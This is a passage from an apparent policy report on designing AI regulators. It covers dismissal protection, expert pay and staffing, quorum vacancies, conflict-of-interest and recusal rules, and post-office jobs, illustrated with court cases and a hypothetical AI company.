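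An AI law that protects only the people who decide cases would have the same gap. Larkfield's allies in government would not need to pressure the panel if they could stop the case from reaching it. A chief investigator with a protected term and no vote on the outcome should therefore have the power to open cases. The investigator should have to publish reasons for refusing a case, so that the researchers who used Larkfield's model to break in could challenge a refusal.

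### Dismissal and independence in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice has moved in almost the opposite direction. In 2013 Spain merged its telecom regulator with its competition authority and several other bodies, and ended the terms of the telecom regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo Almendros, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea Garai. EU telecom law allowed a government to dismiss such officials only if they no longer met the conditions national law had set in advance for the job.

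The two men sued, and in 2016 the Court of Justice ruled in *Ormaetxea Garai* (C-424/15) that Spain was free to merge its regulators, provided that the new body was competent and independent. But the merger alone did not justify ending the members' terms early without rules to safeguard their independence. Otherwise any government could get rid of an awkward regulator by reorganising it. India's government had treated TRAI's members in a very similar way in 2000.

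The court has been even stricter about data protection authorities, which EU law requires to act with "complete independence". Germany's states supervised the authorities that checked private companies' use of data. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), the court held in 2010 that this was unlawful because the risk of political influence was enough, even without proof of interference. It noted that a state government might favour companies that matter to the regional economy, and the minister with Larkfield's data centre in a marginal region is in the same position.

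Two years later, in *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), the court considered everyday supervision. The official who managed Austria's data protection commission was a federal civil servant with a superior in the government, and the commission's staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery. Although no one could instruct the commission on a case, the court found a breach, partly because an official whose superior assesses her work may adjust her decisions in advance to please that superior. It called this "prior compliance". Many of the American patent judges seem to have described something similar to GAO.

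Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, nearly three years before his six-year term was due to end. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), the court again held that a government may reorganise an authority but must normally let the sitting member finish the term. The ruling came in April 2014, when less than six months of the commissioner's term remained. European law gives regulators strong rights, but a government may get most of what it wants before a court can stop it. By contrast, an American court kept Cook in office while she sued.

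These rulings interpret laws on telecoms and data protection, and the wording on independence in Article 70 of the AI Act is much weaker. For now, the choice of authority may therefore matter more for independence than the Act does. If a country gives AI cases to its data protection authority, the government cannot easily dismiss the authority's members over an AI ruling. The country could still move the AI work to another body through a new law or decree, without dismissing anyone.

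### How much control voters should have

Germany argued before the Court of Justice that democracy requires officials to answer to a government that answers to parliament. This argument is close to Roberts' reasoning in Slaughter, and it deserves more sympathy than supporters of independent regulators usually give it. A party could win an election after promising stricter AI safety rules, then find that the AI commission's members think three weeks of testing is plenty and that most of them have four years left in their terms. A few experts would then be deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. Protection from dismissal also equally protects members whom industry has captured.

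The Court of Justice answered that parliaments can still control the authority by appointing its leaders, defining its powers and requiring it to report to them, while courts check that it obeys the law. That is a good answer on who should decide a particular case, but it is less satisfying on general policy, because a new majority might have to wait years for vacancies or pass a new law before the regulator changes course.

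The democratic argument is much weaker in an individual case. People who vote for stricter testing rules have not voted to have Larkfield found in breach of them. A president who controls the verdict can reward companies that support him and punish those that don't. Voters can blame the president for such abuses, as Roberts trusts them to, only if they find out about them. When managers at the patent board reviewed draft rulings, even the parties to the cases usually didn't know.

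Elected politicians should set the acceptable level of risk in general rules, and adjudicators whom they cannot easily dismiss should apply those rules to each company. An EU country can do this through national law if its parliament writes dismissal protection into the statute that creates the panel. In the United States, under Slaughter, the president controls both functions if one commission performs them. Congress would therefore have to move the cases to a separate court, and even then the judges' protection from dismissal might not survive.

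The result will also affect who applies. An engineer thinking of leaving a well-paid job at an AI company for a six-year term will want to know whether they are likely to serve all of it.

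## Recruiting and paying people with AI expertise

An AI engineer who joins a regulator is likely to earn a small fraction of what she earns now. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and that some packages were worth hundreds of millions. Much of that pay comes in shares. The companies' adverts for research engineers that year commonly offered salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 before shares.

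### Pay and staff at three public bodies

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The technology specialists among them would evaluate models and investigate companies, so they would work on cases like Larkfield's. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's computer-based tests. Contracts initially last one year, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six years.

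The call does not state a salary, but EU bodies share a pay scale. The yearly figures below come from the monthly rates in *Remuneration* (2025) by Fusion for Energy, the EU's fusion energy body, and in its separate table for temporary staff. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) matches contract grades to levels of experience.

| Post | Who gets it | Basic pay per year |
|---|---|---|
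| Contract, grade 13 | Under 5 years' experience | €53,400 |
| Contract, grade 14 | 5 to 17 years | €60,400 |
| Contract, grade 16 | 17 years or more | €77,300 |
| Temporary, AD5 | Usual starting grade | €73,800 |
| Temporary, AD8 | Very exceptional cases | €106,900 |

These figures look a little better after tax, because EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, puts grade 14 take-home pay at about €4,050 a month, or €4,880 with the allowance for people who move from abroad.

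The grading rules are rigid even for senior posts. The European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader at the AI Office with at least five years' legal experience, four of them leading or coordinating a team. An outsider would normally have started at AD5, the entry grade for graduates, and existing officials had priority.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the first half of 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit had 36 staff at the end of July, so either some people had left or the two counts cover different people. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, by Politis, puts the safety and compliance units together at 71.

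Low pay is only part of the EU AI Office's staffing problem. Transformer found that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule and political pressure to balance nationalities also shrink the pool of candidates. At least two of the Office's staff moved to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.

The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. That year it advertised research posts at between about £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance. This is far below company pay, yet the institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

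This suggests that quick hiring and interesting work can make up for some of the pay gap. But London already had plenty of AI researchers, and the institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Its staff also don't have to enforce a law, and an engineer who would love trying to break Larkfield's model might not want to deal with the company's lawyers.

The Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026) calls the American centre tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Salaries for most federal civil servants are capped at about $200,000.

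CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026) names him as Collin Burns. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

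By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. If passed, the bill would give applicants some assurance that the centre will still exist in two years.

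### What twenty experts would cost

Suppose the AI Office wants 20 experienced testers and market pay is $1 million a year each, the bottom of Transformer's range. That is about €845,000 at the article's exchange rate.

| | Each, per year | Twenty, per year | Share of €46.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office scale, grade 14 | €60,400 | €1.2 million | 3% |
| Half of market pay | €423,000 | €8.5 million | 18% |

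These figures cover salaries only, not pensions or allowances. The €46.5 million is the Office's starting funding and may cover more than a year, in which case the yearly shares are higher than shown. If market pay is only $500,000, the second row falls to €4.2 million, or 9%. At that salary, 20 people would use up the American centre's entire budget.

The extra €7.2 million a year is small compared with what is at stake in the cases. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of up to €300 million under the AI Act, and will spend heavily on lawyers and expert witnesses to avoid it. Higher pay also reduces the temptation to please a future employer. An expert on grade 14 could multiply her pay by 14 by joining Larkfield, while one on half of market pay could only double it. Higher pay would also compensate applicants for limits on their later jobs, which otherwise put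 some of them off.

The difficulty is mostly political. At €423,000, each tester would earn nearly 50% more than an official starting on the EU's top grade, and the agency's investigators would resent it. A cheaper compromise is to pay half the market rate only to the experts who vote. If five of the 20 experts vote, the total is about €3 million a year. Their higher pay is also easier to justify publicly, because a company gains most by influencing the people who decide.

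A regulator needs a pay scale outside the civil service to pay such salaries. The American accounting regulator, which is legally a private non-profit, has long paid its board members more than $500,000 a year. Control over pay can threaten independence, because a minister who approves salaries or special allowances can use them to reward helpful adjudicators and punish awkward ones. The statute should therefore set a pay range for each post, link it to a published index and forbid cuts during a member's term.

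### Borrowing, sharing and training experts

The AI Office's one-year contracts let it replace people whose knowledge is out of date. But an investigator who starts on Larkfield's case in March may need her manager to renew her contract in September, and her manager answers to a political executive. If the Office is willing to keep people for six years, it should offer them all six once they pass probation. It would lose some flexibility but probably attract more applicants who now have permanent jobs.

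Part-time panel positions suit people who would never leave their main job. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal and the Unified Patent Court both use part-time members. Twenty professors who each sit for 30 days a year provide 600 working days, slightly less than three full-time members would. At €2,000 a day they would cost €1.2 million, the same as 20 full-time testers on grade 14. The daily rate is expensive, but the regulator can choose a specialist in network attacks for Larkfield's case and someone else for the next. The drawback is that members have other employers and clients. Some of the patent court's technical judges also work as patent attorneys, and a professor's laboratory may rely on free computing from an AI company. With a list of 20, the regulator can usually find two people without such a tie, which it could not do with a list of four.

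A full-time secondment from a university provides more continuity. American universities can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time. At the AI Office, the pay gap is small because salaries are decent by academic standards. An academic brings recent research but may never have tested a leading company's unreleased model. She also returns to a department that may depend on company grants, so the regulator needs to know who funds her laboratory as well as who employs her.

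Secondment from a company gives a regulator the most up-to-date knowledge but compromises its independence the most. A tester on loan from Larkfield's competitor knows how long a serious test takes because she was running one last month. But she expects to return to her company, and while at the regulator she could read Larkfield's confidential logs. Even if the regulator pays her salary, she should not vote or work on cases. She could still teach the regulator's staff to run tests, preferably alongside people from other companies, so that the staff don't mistake one company's habits for the standard.

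Training existing staff creates no new ties to industry, but it is slow. India's competition commission gives its digital markets team lectures and workshops on AI. These might prepare an investigator to follow an expert's report, but not to judge whether three weeks of testing was long enough. To learn to judge that, staff would need to spend months running tests themselves, perhaps at a public institute. Some would then leave for better-paid jobs, so the regulator would have to keep training more people than it needs.

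Small countries could share experts. The AI Act already lets national authorities consult its scientific panel, and the AI Office's new recruits may join investigations with member states. A pool of 20 testers could serve many countries that each have only one or two cases a year. The risk is that experts could favor their own country's interests. If Larkfield is a source of national pride in one country, an expert whose career depends on that country's government would be a bad choice for the case, as would an expert from its main rival's country. The pool's managers, not the governments involved, should assign the experts.

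Relaxing the citizenship rule would also help. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. Hiring from outside the EU would require security checks, and some recruits might face pressure from their own governments. But it would cost far less than doubling salaries, and the British institute already does it.

### Empty seats in India

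The Competition Commission of India, which went years without a judicial member, has also fallen below the number of members it needs to make decisions. When its chair, Ashok Kumar Gupta, finished his term on 25 October 2022, only two members remained, and the law required three for a quorum. The government made one of them, Sangeeta Verma, acting chair and later extended the arrangement, according to Outlook Business' *Government Extends Tenure Of Sangeeta Verma As CCI's Acting Chairperson*, but this did not restore the quorum. The government did not advertise for three more members until 23 January 2023, according to Mansharamani's *CCI Continues To Be In Action* (2023).

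Companies need the Commission's clearance for large mergers. By mid-January, deals worth more than 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) were stuck, and around ten had waited about 100 days, according to Livemint's *Deals worth ₹10,000 crore stall as CCI awaits quorum* (2023). Clearance had usually taken 17 or 18 working days.

On 9 February the two members cleared six of the 20 pending deals without a quorum (Patel, 2023, *Six M&A deals approved as Indian regulator bypasses quorum*). They relied on the "doctrine of necessity", which lets a public authority depart from its normal rules when the work must be done and nobody else can do it. The law ministry had approved this, according to *A question of quorum*, a critical editorial in Business Standard.

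The new chair, Ravneet Kaur, took office on 23 May, 210 days after Gupta left. By August the Commission was about to lose both its other members, but an official said mergers were unlikely to suffer (Burugula, 2023, *Lack of quorum at CCI may not stall mergers*). The workaround had made filling empty seats less urgent for the government. Three new members joined just in time, in September.

The same thing happened in 2026. One of those three, Anil Agrawal, left on 14 July, and the term of another, Deepak Anurag, was due to end in September. Bar & Bench's *Anil Agrawal resigns as CCI member* (2026) does not describe Agrawal's departure as a dismissal. *Member Vacancy At Competition Commission Of India* (Malhotra, 2026) shows that the government was still advertising both posts on 23 September. In December, the Competition Commission of India's *The Commission* page listed only Kaur and one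 other member. The Commission has still been approving mergers, including five large ones reported at the end of October in webindia123's *CCI clears five major deals across food, energy, fintech and telecom sectors* (2026), so it is presumably relying on necessity again.

The workaround has limits. Business Standard's *CCI faces quorum crunch as MCA moves to fill two member vacancies* (2026) warned in August that antitrust cases, including those involving Apple and the food delivery company Zomato, could halt without a quorum. Merger law now treats a deal as approved if the Commission has not formed a first view within 30 days. Without the doctrine of necessity, an empty seat would therefore let all mergers through, however harmful, rather than delay them.

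An AI law needs to anticipate vacancies that leave the regulator without a quorum. If Larkfield may release a model unless the regulator objects within 30 days, the company benefits from such a vacancy. If it must wait for approval, the vacancy can keep a harmless model off the market for months. Pausing the deadline until the regulator has a quorum would protect the public but punish companies for the government's delay, so it is better to prevent the vacancy.

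The Commission is also short of the staff who prepare its cases. *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India in the Economy*, a report published by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Finance in August 2025, found that 113 of the Commission's 195 posts were filled in March 2024. The office that investigates suspected breaches had 41 posts, but its staff fell from 23 in 2022–23 to 13 in 2024–25. The digital markets team had seven core posts.

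The Commission had asked for 55 more posts, and the committee wanted the ministry to decide faster. But with 82 posts already vacant, adding 55 would only lower the share filled from 58% to 45% unless recruitment improved. The committee's other suggestions, short contracts for experts and more training, are more likely to help. Both will achieve little without more money, which the committee also requested.

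### How many spare members a regulator needs

To keep its quorum, a regulator should have at least that number of members in office plus the largest number likely to leave in the time it takes to fill a seat. Filling the chair's seat at the Commission took seven months. The table tests this rule on the three episodes, assuming the Commission had started each with five members.

| Year | Members before | Departures | Left in office | Left if it had started with five |
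|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 expected | 1 without new arrivals | 3 |
| 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Five members would have been enough each time. An AI regulator should have six, because some will have worked in the industry and will have to withdraw from cases, as George Apostolakis did at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Having spare members is less useful for covering vacancies if all the terms end together. In August 2014 India's competition appeal tribunal lost its chair and both other members within weeks and could no longer hear appeals, according to Legally India's *Compat now defunct without chairman and members* (2014). Staggered terms would have kept someone in office, though a tribunal of three has almost no room for vacancies.

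Having six seats does not help if the government leaves three of them empty, so the law should make succession automatic. A selection committee would start work a year before each term ends and choose a first candidate and a reserve. If the government has appointed nobody by the last day of the term, the reserve would take the seat the next day and serve until the government appoints someone. If a member resigns, the reserve from the most recent selection would take the seat. This rule would have given the Indian commission a third member on 26 October 2022, because the chair's term had a fixed end date.

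Letting the outgoing member stay on for up to six months is useful but would not have covered the gap, because Gupta's extension would have run out on 25 April 2023, four weeks before Kaur arrived. Lowering the quorum to two would be simpler, but if the chair also had a casting vote, the chair could decide a case alone.

Governments may dislike having a seat filled by a reserve they did not choose, but they can avoid this by appointing someone on time. A greater practical problem is that a reserve may have changed jobs since being selected, perhaps to work for Larkfield. Part-time panel members are good candidates for the reserve list because they already know how to hear a case and the regulator can keep an up-to-date record of their ties to companies.

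## Handling ties to AI companies on appointment and in each case

A record of members' ties to companies is useful only if the regulator has decided which ties should keep a member off a case. Nearly every engineer who could judge Larkfield's tests will have ties of some kind. She may have worked for an AI company and kept her shares, run a university laboratory funded by one company's grants, or written an article about how badly the industry tests its models. Other ties form while she is in office, for example when she starts looking for her next job.

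### The test for apparent bias

English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see a real possibility that an adjudicator was biased. In *When not to sit*, Cooper (2007), a tribunal judge, traces this wording to the House of Lords' ruling in *Porter v Magill*. Courts rarely try to find out whether an adjudicator was actually biased, partly because people can be biased without noticing it.

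This imaginary observer knows whatever the court's own inquiries have found, including facts that the complaining party missed. Those facts can help a member as well as harm her. For example, a past job at Larkfield would look less serious to an observer who knew that she had spent only one summer there, nine years ago, fixing the payroll software.

The rule on money is stricter. A judge with a financial interest in the outcome is disqualified automatically, whatever an observer would think, so a member who owns Larkfield shares cannot hear its case. In the *Pinochet* litigation, the House of Lords extended the rule to cover causes as well as money, because one of the judges was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which was a party. Indirect interests are less clear-cut. In *Energy Probe v. Atomic Energy Control Board* (1984), a case in Canada's Federal Court of Appeal,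 a member of the country's nuclear regulator was president of a company that did business with a licence applicant. The court saw no error in the finding that this was not a direct financial interest. It was too late to argue on appeal that he had appeared biased, because nobody had raised that at trial.

A tribunal cannot keep a disqualified member just to avoid the delay or expense of replacing her. Cooper cites a case in which a judge discovered, on the eve of a trial, that he had known a likely witness for 30 years. He stayed on, but the Court of Appeal held that inconvenience, cost and delay could not justify keeping a disqualified judge. The parties can agree to keep a member, but only if they know all the facts and agree unequivocally. Members therefore have good reason to disclose their ties early and in detail.

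### An economist looks for a job

In October 2000 the Restrictive Practices Court in London began hearing a case about whether manufacturers could keep setting minimum shop prices for non-prescription medicines, as they had been allowed to do since 1970. The Director General of Fair Trading wanted to end the practice. A judge heard the case with an accountant and an economist, Penelope Rowlatt, both of whom had votes.

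A month into the trial, Rowlatt telephoned the consultancy Frontier Economics to ask about part-time work. One of its directors was a principal expert witness for the Director General. His model predicted that few small pharmacies would close if price-fixing ended, and how many would close was probably the most important question in the case. Rowlatt said she had forgotten the connection until someone at Frontier mentioned his name. She told the judge at the first opportunity and suspended her application. Frontier wrote that it had no vacancies, and she offered not to join it for at least two years after the case.

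The three members, Rowlatt included, decided that she could stay. The trade associations defending the price rules appealed and won in the Court of Appeal's *Director General Of Fair Trading v Proprietary Association Of Great Britain* (2000), known as *Re Medicaments (No 2)*. An observer might think that someone who admired Frontier enough to want to work there would trust its experts more than their rivals, and might suspect that she still hoped for a job there eventually. The judges did not find that she had lied when she said she had forgotten, but they thought an observer would have trouble believing her.

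The other two members had done nothing wrong, but they also had to stand down because the trial was well advanced and Rowlatt must already have discussed the economics with them. The Court of Appeal reached this result "with great regret", since the trial court had worked through some 170 files of documents and heard nearly all the witnesses of fact. The case started again before new members, and the Law Gazette's *Costs* reports that the Lord Chancellor did not have to pay for the abandoned hearing.

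This is an alarming precedent for a panel with technical members. The more the judge relies on an engineer to explain Larkfield's logs, the harder it is to argue that the judge can continue alone if the engineer is disqualified. The risk is also high in a small field. The associations counted only about half a dozen economic consultancies and two accountancy firms that did this kind of work, and not many more companies build or test leading AI models.

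Rowlatt's disclosure was prompt, but it came after the call. A regulator should require members to tell its secretary before they approach any possible employer in the field, including consultancies that supply expert witnesses. The secretary can then check the employer's name against the witness list. Members outside the panel should decide any challenge, because Rowlatt's colleagues had to rule on her credibility while she sat with them.

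### A chairman who had helped to plan the pipeline

The Canadian case concerned a regulator's work in an earlier job. In 1972 a group of companies began planning a pipeline to carry Arctic gas south. The government-owned Canada Development Corporation joined the group and put in about $1.2 million. The corporation's president, Marshall Crowe, sat on the group's committees for about a year and took part in decisions such as who should own the pipeline. In October 1973 he became chairman of the National Energy Board, which at the time decided whether companies could build pipelines. In April 1975 the Board assigned him and two other members to the panel that would consider the group's application alongside its competitors'.

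The group's own lawyers raised the problem first, presumably because they did not want to win the permit and then lose it in court. Five of the 88 parties to the hearing objected. The Federal Court of Appeal let Crowe sit (*In re applications under the National Energy Board Act*, 1975). It reasoned that he had represented the government, had never stood to gain or lose personally, and would now face different questions from those the group had studied. It concluded that an informed person who viewed the matter "realistically and practically" would not expect him to decide unfairly.

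The Supreme Court of Canada reversed this decision in 1976 by five votes to three. Chief Justice Laskin thought it was enough that Crowe had helped to work out some of the terms of the application and had supported the decision to make it, even if the questions he had dealt with then were not identical to those before the board. Jones (1977), in *The National Energy Board Case and the Concept of Attitudinal Bias*, agrees, and adds that the silence of the other 83 parties did not invalidate the objections of the five who objected. The dissenting judges replied that such a board has to be staffed with experienced people. The dissent took the phrase about an informed person, which Open Casebook's *Procedural Fairness* gives as the Canadian test, from the judgment that the Court reversed.

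*2016 Developments in Administrative Law Relevant to Energy Law and Regulation* describes how the same regulator had to replace another panel 40 years later. Members hearing the Energy East pipeline case had met privately with a former Quebec premier who was then consulting for the pipeline company. All three panel members stepped down, and their successors threw out the panel's earlier decisions.

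### A doctor who also worked for the benefits agency

James Gillies appealed to a tribunal after the British government refused him a disability benefit. The doctor on the tribunal also examined other claimants for the benefits agency. According to Benefits and Work (2003), an advice site for claimants, he argued that she might unconsciously favour a report by another doctor who did the same job.

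In 2006 the House of Lords rejected this argument. Cooper quotes Baroness Hale's view that professionals on tribunals often judge the kind of decision they make in their own work. She reasoned that an examining doctor gives an independent assessment and has no more interest in refusing a deserving claimant than in approving an undeserving one. Expertise on the tribunal also reduces the need for outside experts, which makes hearings easier for claimants.

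Benefits and Work (2006) complained that the doctor worked virtually full-time for the department. That is a fair point about her income, since someone who depends on one customer may not want to annoy it. But the site had no evidence that the agency rewarded doctors for refusing people, so it is hard to see what she stood to gain.

The doctor had the closest tie of the three members by hours worked, and Rowlatt, who had made one phone call, had the slightest. The courts cared more about how each tie related to the question being decided. Rowlatt wanted something from a firm whose evidence she had to weigh, and Crowe had helped to prepare the application in front of him. The doctor had never examined Gillies and would earn the same whether Gillies won or lost.

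An engineer who drew up Larkfield's three-week testing plan is therefore in Crowe's position and should never hear a case about it, even if she left years ago and sold every share. An engineer who tests models part-time for a public institute is more like the doctor and can probably hear cases. Someone who sells testing services to AI companies is harder to decide on, because Hale's argument assumes that the examiner has no reason to prefer one answer. A company can choose its testers, and a tester known for failing models may get less work.

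A former employee of a large company may never have met the people whose work she is judging. In a case that Cooper describes, a psychiatrist sat on a tribunal reviewing a patient's detention by the health trust that employed him. The Court of Appeal allowed this, but might not have if he had recently worked directly with the staff detaining the patient. By that reasoning, an engineer who built maps for a large technology company could judge its AI laboratory, at least after she had left the company and sold any shares in it.

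Part-time members should not appear as expert witnesses before their own colleagues. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit*, the House of Lords objected to a barrister arguing a case before a lay member he had previously sat with as a judge, because lay members learn to trust the judges they sit with. Cooper thinks the ruling depended on the habits of one tribunal, but engineers who decide cases together also learn to trust each other. Disability Rights UK also records a benefits case, *Cunningham*, in which a commissioner found apparent bias involving examining doctors who sat on tribunals.

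### Opinions in print

Many of the best candidates will have published strong views on AI testing. Courts generally let adjudicators hold opinions on policy but not on the disputed facts of a case. Jones describes J.W. Pickersgill, a former Canadian transport minister who had helped shape the law allowing railways to drop services. As head of the transport commission, he defended the policy in a speech two months before hearings on whether a railway could drop its transcontinental train. He didn't mention the train by name, and a Manitoba judge let him sit.

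Andy Wells was a member of the board that regulated telephone prices in Newfoundland. Daly recounts in *Prejudicial Comments and the Law of Bias* that Wells called a telephone company's executive pay packages "ludicrous" and "unconscionable" before a hearing on whether customers should pay for them, and kept talking to the press during the hearing. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the board's order was void. The court would have tolerated a good deal of bluntness beforehand, but expected more restraint once the hearing had begun.

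Jones reasonably objects that the line between policy and fact is too rigid, because a strong enough opinion on policy can settle a case in advance. An engineer who has written that no company should release such models at all will find it hard to call any testing adequate. But if the regulator barred everyone with published views, it would be left with people who have never thought hard about testing. Someone who has argued in an article that three weeks is generally too short should still be allowed to hear Larkfield's case, but someone who has called Larkfield's own tests a sham in a post should be disqualified.

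### The lobbyist and the professor

In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. She had spent about six years at Meta, first as Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and then in a similar role at WhatsApp. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish commission is its lead supervisor under EU data protection law. The commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

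Sweeney's supporters could point out that she had left Meta some years earlier and that the government had chosen her after an open competition. Her inside knowledge of how such companies prepare for a regulator also counts in her favour, but less than an engineer's would, because lobbyists know best how to persuade officials. With only three commissioners, if she withdrew from every Meta case, she would miss some of the commission's most important work and leave two people to do it.

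The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission that the appointment process lacked safeguards for the regulator's independence. A Commission spokesman replied that member states appoint these officials and that the Commission had no power to intervene. The Commission can't intervene in individual appointments, but it can take a country to court over its rules, as it did with Germany and Austria. No court appears to have ruled on Sweeney's appointment. The complaint did not show that she had favoured Meta, and she had barely started the job.

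In July 2023 the European Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale professor and former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, as its chief competition economist. She had consulted for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, but much of the opposition was about her being American. President Macron asked whether no European was good enough, and five commissioners asked for the decision to be reconsidered. She withdrew eight days after the announcement, citing the controversy over choosing a non-European.

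The case for Scott Morton was strong. She was among the leading scholars of competition in digital markets, she had co-written a paper on how to bring a monopoly case against Google, and about 40 economists defended her publicly. The post also carries no vote. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, told the European Parliament that Scott Morton would have to stay out of only a few cases. But even a few cases can matter a lot, and three of the six companies that the Commission named as "gatekeepers" under its new digital markets law in September 2023 were her former clients.

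Neither government body helped its candidate much. A promise to withdraw from "a few" cases is impossible to check. When it announces an appointment, the appointing authority should publish a list of companies, stating which of their cases the new member will stay out of and until when. Critics could still object that the list was too short or that it left her too little to do, but they could refer to specific companies and dates.

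### The EU scientific panel's rules

The AI Act applies a stricter standard to its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can warn it about risky models. Under Article 68, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must act impartially, take no instructions from anyone and keep information confidential. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

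Public declarations are the best part, because a journalist or a rival company may spot a tie that the Office has missed. The word "independent" is less useful because, although it clearly excludes a current employee of Larkfield, the article does not specify how long ago a job must have ended or whether a research grant counts. The ban is also very wide if read literally. A hospital that builds an AI tool and uses it on its own patients can be a "provider", so the ban could exclude every researcher it employs, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

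Unlike a panel of up to 60 part-time advisers, a tribunal with a dozen technical members can't function well if it turns away many good candidates, so it needs rules that treat some ties to AI companies differently from others. The following rules would be a reasonable start.

| Tie | On appointment | In a case |
|---|---|---|
| Past job or consulting | End any current work; list employers, clients and projects | Never judge her own work; stay out of the company's other cases for a fixed period |
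| Shares or options | Sell or give them up | Stay out while she holds any |
| Research funding | List grants and free computing | Stay out of the funder's cases until a year after the money ends |
| Published views | List them, but do not exclude her | Stay out if she has judged the disputed facts |
| Job application | Withdraw any that are pending | Report it before making contact; stay out if the firm is a party or supplies a witness |

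Shares in an AI company may be difficult to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. A blind trust, where someone else manages the shares, doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the member still knows what the trust holds. If she can't sell her shares and isn't willing to give them up, the regulator should use her as a teacher or as a non-voting adviser on other companies' cases.

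### How many members are left

Suppose an AI tribunal has 12 technical members. Six came from three leading AI companies, including Larkfield, with two from each. Each case needs two technical members. The table shows who could hear cases about Larkfield under increasingly strict rules.

| Members who must stay out | Members left | Of whom worked at a leading company | Cases at once |
|---|---|---|---|
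| Nobody | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Former Larkfield staff | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Former staff of its competitors too | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Three more with other ties | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The figures are invented, but they show how quickly rules that sound reasonable can use up a pool of members. In the last row, one illness would leave the tribunal with no spare member. To hear three cases at once, it would need 24 technical members with the same mix of backgrounds, half of whom could never sit on a case about any of the three companies.

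The third column probably shows the more serious problem. Barring competitors' former staff removes everyone who has tested a leading company's model from the inside, and that experience was the main reason for recruiting them. Under the narrower rule, the tribunal could pair a member from one of the other two companies with someone who has never worked for any of the three. It has enough people to do that in four cases at once.

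The wider rule does address two real risks of bias. A former employee of Larkfield's competitor might enjoy seeing Larkfield punished, though this is much less of a concern once she has sold her shares and is not seeking to go back. She might also be too lenient if she used to spend three weeks on the same tests, because a ruling that three weeks is inadequate could also condemn her own work. This second risk arises only when her past work followed the disputed practice, and the tribunal can keep her off those cases without barring her from all the others.

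Strict rules on funding also let a company disqualify members by funding their work. Suppose the three members with "other ties" are professors whose ties arose when Larkfield gave their laboratories free computing. At the cost of some computer time, Larkfield would have cut the number of cases the tribunal can hear against it from three to one. Members should therefore accept no new money or computing from AI companies during their terms. A company's gift to a member's university should count against her only if she controls the money or her salary depends on it.

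Recusal cannot deal with a job that a member hopes to get from Larkfield but has not yet mentioned to anyone.

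## Setting rules for jobs after office

An engineer who hears Larkfield's case in the last year of her term is probably already thinking about her next job, which could be at Larkfield. Many governments respond with a cooling-off period, when the law bars people who have left office from taking certain jobs. But this rule deters some of the people a regulator most wants, so it matters whether the prospect of an industry job changes decisions.

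### Two ways a future job could matter

The prospect of a job in industry could make her more lenient or tougher, depending on why AI companies hire former adjudicators. If they hire them for their friendships inside the regulator, or prefer people who never caused them trouble, she gains by going easy on Larkfield. If they hire them because they understand testing and the law, she gains by asking Larkfield hard questions and writing a decision that survives an appeal. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls the first possibility the "rent-seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis.

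Both could be true of the same person. She might be tough in a public ruling but lenient when Larkfield's lawyers ask for another month to hand over documents. Most studies measure only one kind of decision, which partly explains why they disagree.

### Evidence of leniency

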